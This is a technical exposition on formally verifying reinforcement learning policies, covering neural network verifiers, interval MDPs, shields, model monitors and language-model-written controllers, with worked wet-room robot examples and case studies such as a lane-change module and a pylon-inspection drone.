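When the state space is continuous, a program has to check whole regions of states. A *neural network verifier* checks whether the network chooses an unsafe action anywhere in a given region of inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, even if its sensor readings are slightly off.

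The simplest verifiers compute a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. This is fast, but the computed ranges can be wider than the true ones. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0, but the verifier only concludes that it lies between −1 and 1, because the two ranges don't capture the fact that the neurons are always equal. Splitting the input range in half and checking each half separately narrows the computed output range to between −0.5 and 0.5.

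If the computed range contains no unsafe output, the network is safe on the whole region. If it contains only unsafe outputs, the network is unsafe there. If it contains both, the result is inconclusive, so the verifier splits the region and checks each part. Exact solvers always reach an answer, but the problem is NP-hard, and their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

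Marzari and colleagues compare tools from an international competition for neural network verifiers on small policies, including ones for balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Methods that propagate bounds overtook the exact solvers as the number of questions grew. The survey also covers tools that map all the inputs for which a network's output is wrong. On one aircraft benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to produce the complete map, while the approximate tool PREMAP found 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds. For the spacecraft policy, PREMAP found 75.1% in 85 seconds.

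These results concern single decisions, and a policy can fail such a check even though it is safe in operation. Suppose a robot uses 1% of its battery per step and must never run out of charge. Its network fully recharges the battery whenever the level is between 2% and 29%, but keeps driving at 1%. The network fails a check of that decision, although a robot that starts fully charged never gets down to 1% because it recharges at 29%. Conversely, a series of individually acceptable decisions can end in a crash. Marzari and colleagues report that checks over many steps have no standard benchmarks, so there are no comparable figures for them.

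### Bounds over several steps

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) combines checks of single decisions with a model of motion. The policy it checks is a neural network that advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft, replacing a lookup table that takes up too much memory on board. The method divides the states into cells and uses a verifier to find all the advice the network might give in each cell. It then computes the probability of reaching an unsafe cell if the network always gave the worst of that advice.

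This would be useless for a policy that randomizes, since the network may give every action some probability in every cell, and the worst action would always count. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore bound the probability of each action. The result is an *interval MDP*, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single number. Their method works as follows:

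1. Start with a region that contains the initial states.
2. For each action, use an optimisation solver to find the highest and lowest output of the network in the region, and convert these into a range of probabilities.
3. If a range is wider than a chosen threshold, split the region and repeat step 2 for each part.
4. Compute a region that contains every state to which each action can lead.
5. Continue from the new regions until the run is k steps long.

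From these ranges, a solver then picks the probabilities that make failure most likely. Bacci and Parker prove that the resulting failure probability is at least as high as the true violation probability from any initial state. They used an extension of PRISM as the solver, and Volk and colleagues describe support for interval MDPs in Storm as well.

In step 2, the network converts its outputs z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which gives action j the probability exp(zⱼ)/Σᵢ exp(zᵢ). A safe upper limit on an action's probability uses that action's highest output and the lowest outputs of the others. The formula in the paper uses 1 minus the lowest output in place of the lowest output. This is presumably a misprint, because for two actions whose outputs are both exactly 0, it would give an upper limit of 0.27, which is below the true probability of 0.5.

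Small gaps between the limits grow over time. Suppose the network's probability of a fatal action lies between 0.1 and 0.3 in some region, and the robot otherwise stays in that region. Over three steps, the upper bound on the probability of a fatal action is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. If every state the robot passes through has a probability of 0.1, the true value is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

### How loose the bounds are

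Bacci and Parker tested policies for a ball that a paddle must keep bouncing, a car that must not hit the one in front, and a pendulum that must stay upright. They varied the shape of the regions, the threshold for splitting them, and whether the program merges a new region into an earlier one that contains it. The table gives the lowest and highest bound for each task:

| Task | Steps | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
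|---|---|---|---|
| ball, small range of starting speeds | 20 | 0 (1 minute) | 0 (2 minutes) |
| ball, large range of starting speeds | 20 | 0 (33 minutes) | 0.63 (30 minutes) |
| car | 7 | 0.031 (152 minutes) | 0.62 (29 minutes) |
| pendulum | 6 | 0.057 (69 minutes) | 0.057 (71 minutes) |

Both bounds in the second row are for the same policy. Octagonal regions prove that it never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 from rectangular regions is entirely due to looseness. A bound below the permitted limit proves that the policy is safe for k steps, but a bound above it is inconclusive, and the engineer has to try again with finer regions or a different shape.

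The horizons are typically the longest that the program could handle in three hours, and they can be very short. The car may start 3 metres behind the other car and 4 metres per second faster, and it can only brake at 1 metre per second squared. Even at full braking, it then hits the other car after about 0.84 seconds. The bound for seven steps is far below 1, so those steps must end before the crash. Over a slightly longer horizon, the true worst-case probability of a crash is 1 for every policy.

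Bacci and Parker's networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, so even the larger ones had only about 4,500 weights. Policies that don't randomize are easier to check. Gross and Spieker describe a 2021 method by Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker that can prove such a policy safe for an unlimited time.

All of these methods need a model of the system's motion. In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) use a second neural network, trained on data, as this model and estimate a limit on its errors from held-out data. They then compute all states that the controller can reach in a fixed time under worst-case errors. If any of these states is unsafe, they label the controller unsafe, although those errors may never occur in the real system. They then work backwards from the unsafe states to find starting states from which the controller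 is still safe.

### Grouping states by predicates

*Predicate abstraction* groups states by yes-or-no facts instead of by shape. The user supplies the facts, such as "the battery is below 50%", and states that agree on every fact form one group. One group leads to another if the network's action in some state of the first leads to a state in the second. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), Vinzent and colleagues applied it to neural network policies in 2022.

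With only the fact "below 50%", the method raises a false alarm for the battery robot. The robot can enter the group below 50%, and that group contains the state at 1%, from which the network drives until the battery is flat. The alarm disappears if the user adds the fact "below 25%". From levels between 25% and 49%, the network either recharges or drives to a level no lower than 29%, so the robot never enters the group below 25%.

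Standard predicate abstraction ignores the policy and allows every action. No choice of facts could therefore prove this robot safe, because a robot that never recharges runs out of charge. Vinzent and colleagues' version outperformed the standard one on planning problems and could handle more cases than listing the states or bounded model checking. But it needs the network's weights and a formal model of the task, and the user has to find the right facts. Most of its optimisations work only for *ReLU* networks, whose neurons compute max(z, 0).

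### Certificates and simpler substitutes

A certificate function can prove a continuous system safe for an unlimited time without dividing the state space into regions. If the certificate is a neural network, a verifier has to check it too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods shift the burden of verification without removing it. A failed check may mean that the policy is unsafe, that the certificate is poor, or that the verifier's bounds are too loose.

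*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the best network verifiers of the time were ineffective for unlimited runs of systems with complex dynamics. Its method leaves the network unverified and derives from it a much simpler program, whose actions stay close to the network's but which does not have to perform as well. A verifier proves that the program keeps the system within a safe set of states. During operation, the network controls the system, and the program takes over whenever the system is about to leave that set. The size of the network does not matter for the proof, but the proof covers only the network and program together, as with a shield. If the method finds no suitable program, the network may still be safe.

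### Controllers written by language models

A language model is far too large for a verifier that analyses weights, but it can write a controller that is small enough to check. *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (Yang, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for this called GLM2FSA. It prompts GPT-3 for the steps of a task and translates each step into a state of an automaton. This automaton is the controller, whereas a safety automaton only detects violations. Words such as "if", "wait" and "until" determine the transitions. For example, "wait for the cars to pass" becomes a loop that ends when the cars have passed.

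The user supplies a model of the environment and an LTL specification. The model checker NuSMV explores the product of the controller and the environment model. If the product violates the specification, NuSMV returns a counterexample, which the user turns into a new prompt for the language model.

In one example, GPT-3 generated instructions for crossing a road at a traffic light: find the light, wait for green, look both ways, and cross if no cars are coming. In the first counterexample, the pedestrian never walks up to the crossing. GPT-3 added that step, but the second counterexample involved a more dangerous mistake, in which the light turns red again while the pedestrian waits for cars to pass and the instructions still allow crossing. The third version, which requires a green light and an empty road at the same moment, passed.

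This check is exact for the automaton. It covers every run that the user's model allows, and a counterexample is a real run of the controller in that model. The guarantee applies only if the robot follows the automaton rather than the original text, and it does not cover the language model's other answers.

The translation can also change the meaning. GLM2FSA treats a verb phrase as an action if no keyword marks it as a condition. "Unless" is not a listed keyword, so "cross unless a car is coming" would not produce the intended condition. The same action may also have different names in the controller and the user's model, so the algorithm uses the language model to check whether two phrases, such as "cross the road" and "walk across the road", have the same effect. A wrong answer could make a good controller fail verification or a bad one pass.

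The paper's NuSMV program contains a discrepancy of this kind. Its pedestrian crosses as soon as the light is green, without first checking for cars as GPT-3's instructions require. Model checking cannot reveal the omission, because the program also assumes that no car comes while the light is green.

*Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2024) presents the successor to GLM2FSA. This method also asks the language model what must be true before each action and what will be true afterwards. A second model compares these conditions with camera images, and the controller waits if the result is uncertain.

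The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes similar checks for software agents that use language models. A state includes the agent's memory and previous tool calls, and the labels are facts such as "personal data exposed" or "budget exceeded". Some systems build the model from plans the agent has written, so the check covers only the behaviour in those plans. Others fix the model in advance and allow the language model to give any answer at any point. An agent that passes the second kind of check is safe whatever the language model does, but a failure may depend on an answer the language model would never give.

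### Checking the language model itself

Manganaris and colleagues describe how robotics is moving towards general-purpose foundation models, which are mostly *transformers*, the type of network behind language models. Marzari and colleagues list transformers as an open problem for methods that bound a network's output, because a transformer's internal calculations do not fit the usual approximations and its input is a history of varying length.

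Building the Markov chain on demand avoids the first obstacle because it needs only the policy's chosen actions. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state to a language model in words, convert its reply into an action, and pass the resulting chain to Storm. They tested five models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, about a million times as many as Bacci and Parker's networks had. The largest chain they completed had only 691 states. The smallest model, which reasons at length before it answers, took more than four hours for a chain of 17 states and exceeded the five-hour limit on a simplified stock market.

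The language models were mostly poor controllers. On a slippery 4-by-4 grid with four holes, four of the five models fell into a hole with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but it reached only four squares and never got to the goal. Its four states and ten transitions match a policy that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top row.

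As before, a violation probability above the limit means that the policy is unsafe in the model. The policy here consists of the language model, the wording of the prompt, the program that interprets the replies, and a fixed random seed. Changing any of these requires a new check. The method also gives the language model no memory. An agent that reads its whole conversation before each decision would need a separate state for every possible conversation.

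In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) uses much larger language models to write the weights of a small ReLU network. Storm then checks that network, not the language models, as the policy. This works because a few neurons can express a simple rule. For a whole number f, max(f − 2, 0) − max(f − 3, 0) is 1 if f is at least 3, and 0 otherwise, so two neurons can test whether a taxi has at least three units of fuel.

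Two language models each wrote three networks for each of three tasks, and all 18 networks achieved the best possible probability at the first attempt. Gross also set a harder requirement about fuel reserves and gave the language models a list of optimal actions to use in correcting their networks. In one of six runs, the corrections raised the network's agreement with the list to 98.4% but caused it to violate the safety requirement. Storm detected the violation, and after one round of feedback the language model produced a network that met the requirement.

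## When the model or the specification is wrong

If the model differs from the real building, or the specification leaves out a danger, the robot can still ruin the carpet or hurt somebody even though the proof is correct. Some of these errors change the risk by an amount that can be calculated, while others make the computed risk meaningless.

### Wrong probabilities

The wet-room robot breaks its rule in 4% of runs if, in each step on the wet floor, it slips onto the carpet with probability 0.1 and reaches the dryer with probability 0.4. Suppose engineers measured these probabilities with new wheels, and worn wheels change them to 0.2 and 0.3. The violation probability x from the wet room then satisfies x = 0.5x + 0.2, so x = 0.4. From the hall, the violation probability is 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.08, so a change in one row of the table has doubled the risk.

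To state a general bound, we need to measure how wrong a row is. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. For the wet room it is 0.1, because worn wheels shift 0.1 of the probability from the dryer to the carpet.

Suppose every row is off by at most ε, and imagine the modelled robot and the real one moving side by side. As long as both are in the same place, their random moves can be coordinated so that they make the same move with probability at least 1 − ε. They are then still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. If they have stayed together, either both have broken the rule or neither has. The probabilities of a violation within H steps therefore differ by at most

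1 − (1 − ε)^H.

Like Fu and Topcu's bound, this one does not depend on the size of the safety automaton. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a more general version that does not require the two models to have the same states. No smaller bound holds in general, because in some models the difference equals the bound.

With ε = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, the bound is about 9.5 percentage points. If the computed risk is 1%, the true risk could be more than 10%. To keep the shift below one point over 1,000 steps, every row has to be accurate to within about 0.00001. At 10,000 steps, an ε of 0.0001 allows a shift of 63 points, which makes the computed risk nearly useless.

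### Errors where the robot lingers

The bound is often far too pessimistic because it allows for an error at every step. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) discusses an alternative from control theory that needs no step limit. It multiplies ε by the expected number of steps until the run either breaks the rule or reaches a state from which it can no longer break it. The wet-room robot takes one step to leave the hall and spends an average of 0.2 · 2 = 0.4 steps in the wet room, so the bound is 0.1 · 1.4 = 0.14. Only the wet-room row is wrong, and counting only the steps taken there gives 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.04, which is exactly the increase from 4% to 8%.

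The same calculation shows which numbers engineers should measure most carefully. At each step on the sticky floor, the robot has a one in ten million chance of slipping and the same chance of reaching the dryer, so it stays there for five million steps on average and its risk is 0.5. If an error of one in twenty million shifts probability from the dryer to the carpet, the risk rises to 0.75. No realistic test of a single step could detect an error that small. A larger error in a room that the robot crosses once would hardly matter.

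### A missing transition

The alternative bound requires both models to agree on which states can still lead to a violation. A missing transition can break this condition. Spork and colleagues give an example of three states whose behaviour differs by at most ε per step, where ε can be arbitrarily small, but whose probabilities of eventually reaching the goal are 0, 0.5 and 1.

Proofs of zero risk are the most exposed to this. With the non-slip mat, the wet-room robot stays in the room with probability 0.6, reaches the dryer with probability 0.4 and never breaks its rule. Now somebody props open the back door that the model leaves out, and half of the robot's trips to the dryer end in the hall instead. Let w be the risk from the wet room and h the risk for a wet robot in the hall. Then

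w = 0.6w + 0.2h and h = 0.8 + 0.2w,

which gives w = 0.44. From the start, the violation probability is 0.2 · 0.44, or about 8.9%.

If the model omits a very unlikely transition, the added risk is negligible in one run but not over many. If the mat slides with probability one in a million per step, about one run in two million ends with a wet robot on the carpet. A fleet that completes two million runs has a 63% chance of at least one violation.

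### Wrong labels

A policy with memory tracks the automaton's state at run time using labels from sensors. Suppose a robot goes to the dryer whenever its automaton is in the state "wet". With correct labels, it never breaks the rule against driving onto the carpet while wet. If it enters the wet room in 20% of runs and its camera fails to detect the water in 5% of those, it drives onto the carpet wet in 1% of all runs. These violations will not appear in the robot's log, because the automaton gets its labels from the same camera and stays in the state "dry".

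A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved an error of this kind. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software of an Uber test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, so a proof about how the car treats objects labelled "pedestrian" would not have applied to her.

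Verification usually excludes such errors by assumption. Dinh and Holvoet, in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, check the policy of an inspection drone and assume that it always reads its state variables correctly. They note that designers can add the value "unknown" to a variable, so that the policy has to handle a drone that cannot tell whether it is flying. This helps when the sensor can detect that its reading is uncertain, but not when a camera reports a wrong label with high confidence. If engineers know how often that happens, they can include both the true and the perceived label in the state and treat misreadings as random events. This method gives the 1% figure above.

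### Rules that omit a hazard

The Tempe car's designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Verification can't reveal a danger that is missing from both the model and the specification.

A rule can also miss a hazard by not looking far enough ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a simulation where an agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but may end in a violation. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, compared with none when the shield looked 100 steps ahead. The designer has to know how long a danger can take to appear, because the 75-step calculation gives no sign that 75 steps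 are too few.

### Solving for the worst case

If engineers can't determine a probability exactly, they can often give a range for it and use an interval MDP. Interval MDPs belong to the wider class of *robust MDPs*, in which each row may be any member of a given set of distributions. To find the safest policy, the solver assumes the worst distribution the intervals allow:

x(s, q) = minₐ maxₚ Σ p(s′) · x(s′, δ(q, L(s′))).

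Here p ranges over all distributions that fit the intervals for action a in state s. For a fixed policy, the minimum over actions drops out.

Suppose the wet-room robot slips onto the carpet with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, reaches the dryer with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and stays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The solver first assigns each outcome its lowest probability, for a total of 0.75, then distributes the remaining 0.25, starting with the worst outcome. It adds 0.15 to the carpet, which brings it to its limit of 0.2, and 0.1 to staying in the wet room, which is riskier than reaching the dryer. The worst-case risk from the wet room, x, then satisfies x = 0.5x + 0.2, so it is 40%, and the worst-case risk from the hall is 8%. Distributing the 0.25 in the opposite order gives a best-case risk from the hall of about 1.8%.

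If the intervals are correct, the true risk lies between these two figures. The product with a safety automaton works as before. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers combining interval MDPs with automata.

The worst case used in verification can be more severe than any that could occur in reality. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, explains how the usual step-by-step algorithms extend to models in which the probabilities for each state and action vary independently. Suppose a building has two wet rooms, and only one can be slippery at a time, depending on the wind direction. Intervals cannot express this connection, so the solver's worst case has both rooms slippery at once. The guarantee still holds, but the solver may reject a robot that is safe enough.

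### Shields from a fixed set of data

The intervals have to come from somewhere, and a common source is a log of earlier runs. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from such a log for an agent that must learn without any new trials. For an action that appears N times in the log, they put an interval of half-width

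η = √(ln(2/δ′) / 2N)

around each estimated probability, where δ′ is the permitted chance of error, 10% in their experiments, divided by the number of transitions in the model. With probability at least 90%, all the intervals then contain the true values.

The wet-room robot's model has seven transitions. If the log contains 100 steps on the wet floor and the estimates are exactly right, the half-width is 0.157 and the worst-case risk from the wet room is 0.51, compared with a true risk of 0.2. With 10,000 steps, the half-width falls to 0.016 and the worst-case risk to 0.23. A shield based on a short log therefore blocks many acceptable actions.

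The shield allows an action if the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state is above a threshold. The learning algorithm then improves on the policy that produced the log, using only allowed actions. Where the log has too few examples, it uses the old policy, after the shield has removed that policy's unsafe actions.

Galesloot and colleagues compared two learning algorithms with and without the shield on three small benchmarks and a version of *Pac-Man* with about 118,000 states, repeating every experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In *Pac-Man*, the ten worst shielded runs performed better on average than a typical unshielded run for every log size. With large logs, the difference mostly disappeared. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the shielded agent with a small log avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

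The paper's summary lists only the data and the safe and unsafe states as inputs, but the method also requires a list of possible transitions. A log cannot supply that list, because a transition that never appears in the log may still be possible. The intervals therefore protect against wrong probabilities but not against missing transitions, such as the one created by the propped-open door. As with a δ-shield, the threshold limits the risk of each action but not the risk of the whole run.

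Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, extend the idea to continuous motion with unknown equations. They estimate the motion from recorded data, using a statistical method that also bounds the error, and divide the state space into cells. The intervals on the transitions between cells account for estimation error, random disturbances and cell size. They tested the method on several systems, including a simulated spacecraft with a six-dimensional state.

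The proof requires a limit on how sharply the unknown motion can vary, which cannot come from the data alone. It also requires bounded disturbances. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, one will eventually push the system out of any bounded safe region, so no policy is safe forever.

### Shields that change during learning

An agent that is still learning keeps collecting data, which can be used to improve its shield. Brorholt and colleagues start with a known list of transitions and no data. After every 1,000 training episodes, their program re-estimates the transition probabilities, and PRISM uses them to compute a new shield. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%, even in the worst case. If no action qualifies, it allows those closest in safety to the safest one.

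A cautious shield blocks untried actions as well as those known to be dangerous. A blocked action produces no data, so its interval never shrinks and the shield may block it forever. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random among all actions. This keeps the estimates improving but gives up the protection during training that shields originally offered.

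They tested the method in five simulated environments and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the probability that an episode under the final policy is unsafe, depending on how often the program updated the shield:

| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 episodes | Every 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 12.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| ant walking around a predator | 9.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
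| field with sinkholes | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| choice between two roads | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| checkpoints near a gravity well | 0.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

Without a shield, the final policy of the agent near the gravity well was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, so the shield makes a large difference there. The 0.0% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because that agent's average reward was negative.

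In the aircraft environment, the risk stayed above 5% at every update rate. The shield had to use its fallback most of the time, because the other aircraft moves at random and its behaviour takes a lot of data to learn. Cautious estimates did not always produce safer policies. The agent first finds a mediocre route and collects data on it, which narrows the intervals there. A better route that it has seldom tried still has wide intervals and looks more dangerous, so the shield keeps the agent on the mediocre one.

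### Monitoring the model

A program can watch for signs that the model is wrong while the system runs, instead of allowing for every possible error in advance. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with several candidate models, each with its own proof of which actions are safe. The agent may take only actions that are safe in all of them. After each step, a *model monitor* checks whether each candidate allows what just happened. The program discards those that don't, which usually gives the agent more actions to choose from. One version of the algorithm chooses safe actions whose outcomes will help distinguish the remaining candidates.

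The theorem guarantees that the agent never leaves the safe states, during learning or afterwards, if one of the original candidate models is accurate. The accurate model never conflicts with an observation, so the program never discards it, and every action the agent takes is safe in that model.

Some candidate models can be generated automatically. Fulton and Platzer describe automatic changes to a model, such as adding a disturbance to the equations or letting a fixed obstacle move in a circle. Each change also adjusts the model's controller and proof. They tested their method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. It had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method.

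The car near the cliff shows the limits. Suppose one candidate model allows pushes of up to 1 unit and another allows pushes of up to 2. At speed 4, the car needs a distance of 10 units under the first model and 13 under the second, so it must allow 13. If the actual pushes never exceed 1 unit, no observation will contradict the second model, because it allows small pushes too, and the car will keep braking early forever. Fulton and Platzer's proof that the wrong candidates are eventually ruled out assumes that in every state some safe action can expose each of them, which is not the case here.

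If a push of 3 units arrives, both candidate models are wrong and the program discards them. The published algorithm allows every action that is safe in all remaining models, so with no models left, it allows every action. As with the shield for the water tank, the designer has to add a fallback for this case.

A monitor of this kind also detects only events that a model rules out. If worn wheels double the chance of a slip, the monitor misses the change, because slips were already possible. Bian and Abate's theorem implies a limit on how quickly anyone could notice a small change. Suppose the rows of two models differ by at most 0.0001, and an observer sees a 1,000-step run from one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The best possible observer guesses the right model at most 55% of the time. Detecting such a change reliably takes many runs, and the system may break the rule in some of them.

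### Using the automaton without a model

When no usable model exists, a designer can still use the safety automaton, but without a proof that the policy satisfies it. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) run the automaton alongside the learning agent and assign a cost whenever the automaton enters a violating state. The agent must maximise its reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. It also receives the automaton's current state as an input, so it learns in the product of the environment and the automaton without anyone having to construct that product explicitly.

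They tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. The automaton reads the distance to the nearest hazard in ten steps, and contact is a violation. Both the new method and the baseline used the same learning algorithm with a cost limit of 25 per episode, but only the new method gave the agent the automaton's state. The table shows four of the twelve tasks, with all values as fractions of what an agent without any cost limit achieved:

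| Task | Reward, baseline | Reward, with automaton state | Violations, baseline | Violations, with automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple robot pushes box | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| the same, harder version | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| simple robot moves to goal, harder version | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| car presses buttons, harder version | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Agents that knew the automaton's state accumulated less cost over the whole of training in eleven of the twelve tasks, and they had fewer violations at the end of training in nine. Quint and colleagues report that their method beats the baseline outright in six tasks, meaning that it is at least as good on both reward and cost. That count uses cost over all of training, and it falls to four with violations at the end of training instead.

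Violations did not reach zero in any of the twelve tasks. A limit on the expected cost permits some violations by design, and the learning algorithm does not guarantee that the policy will meet even that limit. Without a model, no one can compute the finished policy's violation probability, so testers have to estimate it from trial runs.

A stricter version does rule out violations for some rules. Before each action, the program checks whether the action would take the automaton into a violating state and, if so, switches to the agent's next choice. This eliminated violations in three Atari games but sometimes lowered the reward. In *Breakout*, a rule that kept the paddle close to the ball reduced the average score from 272 to 218. The method works if every state has an action that is certain to obey the rule, as is the case for a ban on moving left and right in quick alternation. Like a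 shield, it can't prevent the wet-room robot from slipping.

### A lane-change program that moved the wrong way

Engineers have also applied these methods to software for real vehicles. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019), in *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, examined a lane-change module that the Swedish company Zenuity was developing. The module receives lane-change requests, tracks the manoeuvre and sends commands to a path planner. The rule was that the car must always move to the side it is signalling.

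The module broke this rule. In some cases, the car could signal right, check for traffic on the right and then move left. Selvaraj and colleagues translated the program by hand into a finite-state model. Combined with the rule, the model had 1,522,117 reachable states. The search took less than a second and produced a counterexample of 43 events. A second model checker, working on a separate translation, also found the error. A third tool, designed to prove properties of the program code directly, could not complete the proof, and its output did not show whether the code was wrong or the tool needed more guidance.

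The model covers only this module and leaves out the sensors, the path planner and the controller that steers the car. Selvaraj and colleagues stress that the correctness of these parts is just as crucial. Even if a corrected module chose the right side every time, the car could still hit a vehicle that its sensors had missed. A mistake in the translation by hand could also hide a real error or produce a false alarm.

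### A drone with a list of conditions

Dinh and Holvoet's drone inspects electricity pylons, and its policy has run on a real aircraft. The policy reads 16 variables, such as the battery and radio link states, and chooses from 17 actions. The variables have 221,184 possible combinations of values. Among other things, the drone must land only in permitted zones, never fly without permission, and always tell the operator about a low battery or a blocked path.

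They first assumed nothing about the surroundings, so every variable could change to any value at any time. Each counterexample revealed a condition that the policy depended on. They added it as an assumption and repeated the check until the rule held. They had to assume, for example, that the drone starts in a landing zone, that its location changes only while it is flying, and that it never loses the radio link completely.

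The result is a list of the circumstances in which the policy is safe, which is useful to an operator. But each new assumption rules out a counterexample, whether or not it could happen in practice. A real radio link can fail, and the drone's variables include the value "lost". When the link is lost, nobody can guarantee that the operator receives a warning, so the proof excludes that case.

Only two of five model checkers could check the complete policy within 20 minutes per rule. NuSMV, which uses symbolic methods, took less than a second for each rule. Alloy took a few seconds but searched only runs of up to 50 steps.

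### Advice for avoiding other aircraft

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. Its designers used an MDP to compute the advice it gives pilots and stored that advice in a table. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used a theorem prover to determine the positions and speeds at which each piece of advice is safe. They compared the results with a version of the system still in development and found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem.

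Such conflicts can occur even if the table solves the MDP exactly. The solution balances avoiding collisions against avoiding needless alerts, so its advice is not always the safest. The theorem also assumes, among other things, that the pilot follows the advice.

Brorholt and colleagues' much simpler aircraft model, with 1,665 states, does allow for a pilot who fails to follow an instruction. In the model, the other aircraft passes by horizontally and changes altitude at random, but a real pilot in that aircraft may also be trying to avoid a collision. If both aircraft climb at the same time, neither manoeuvre helps.
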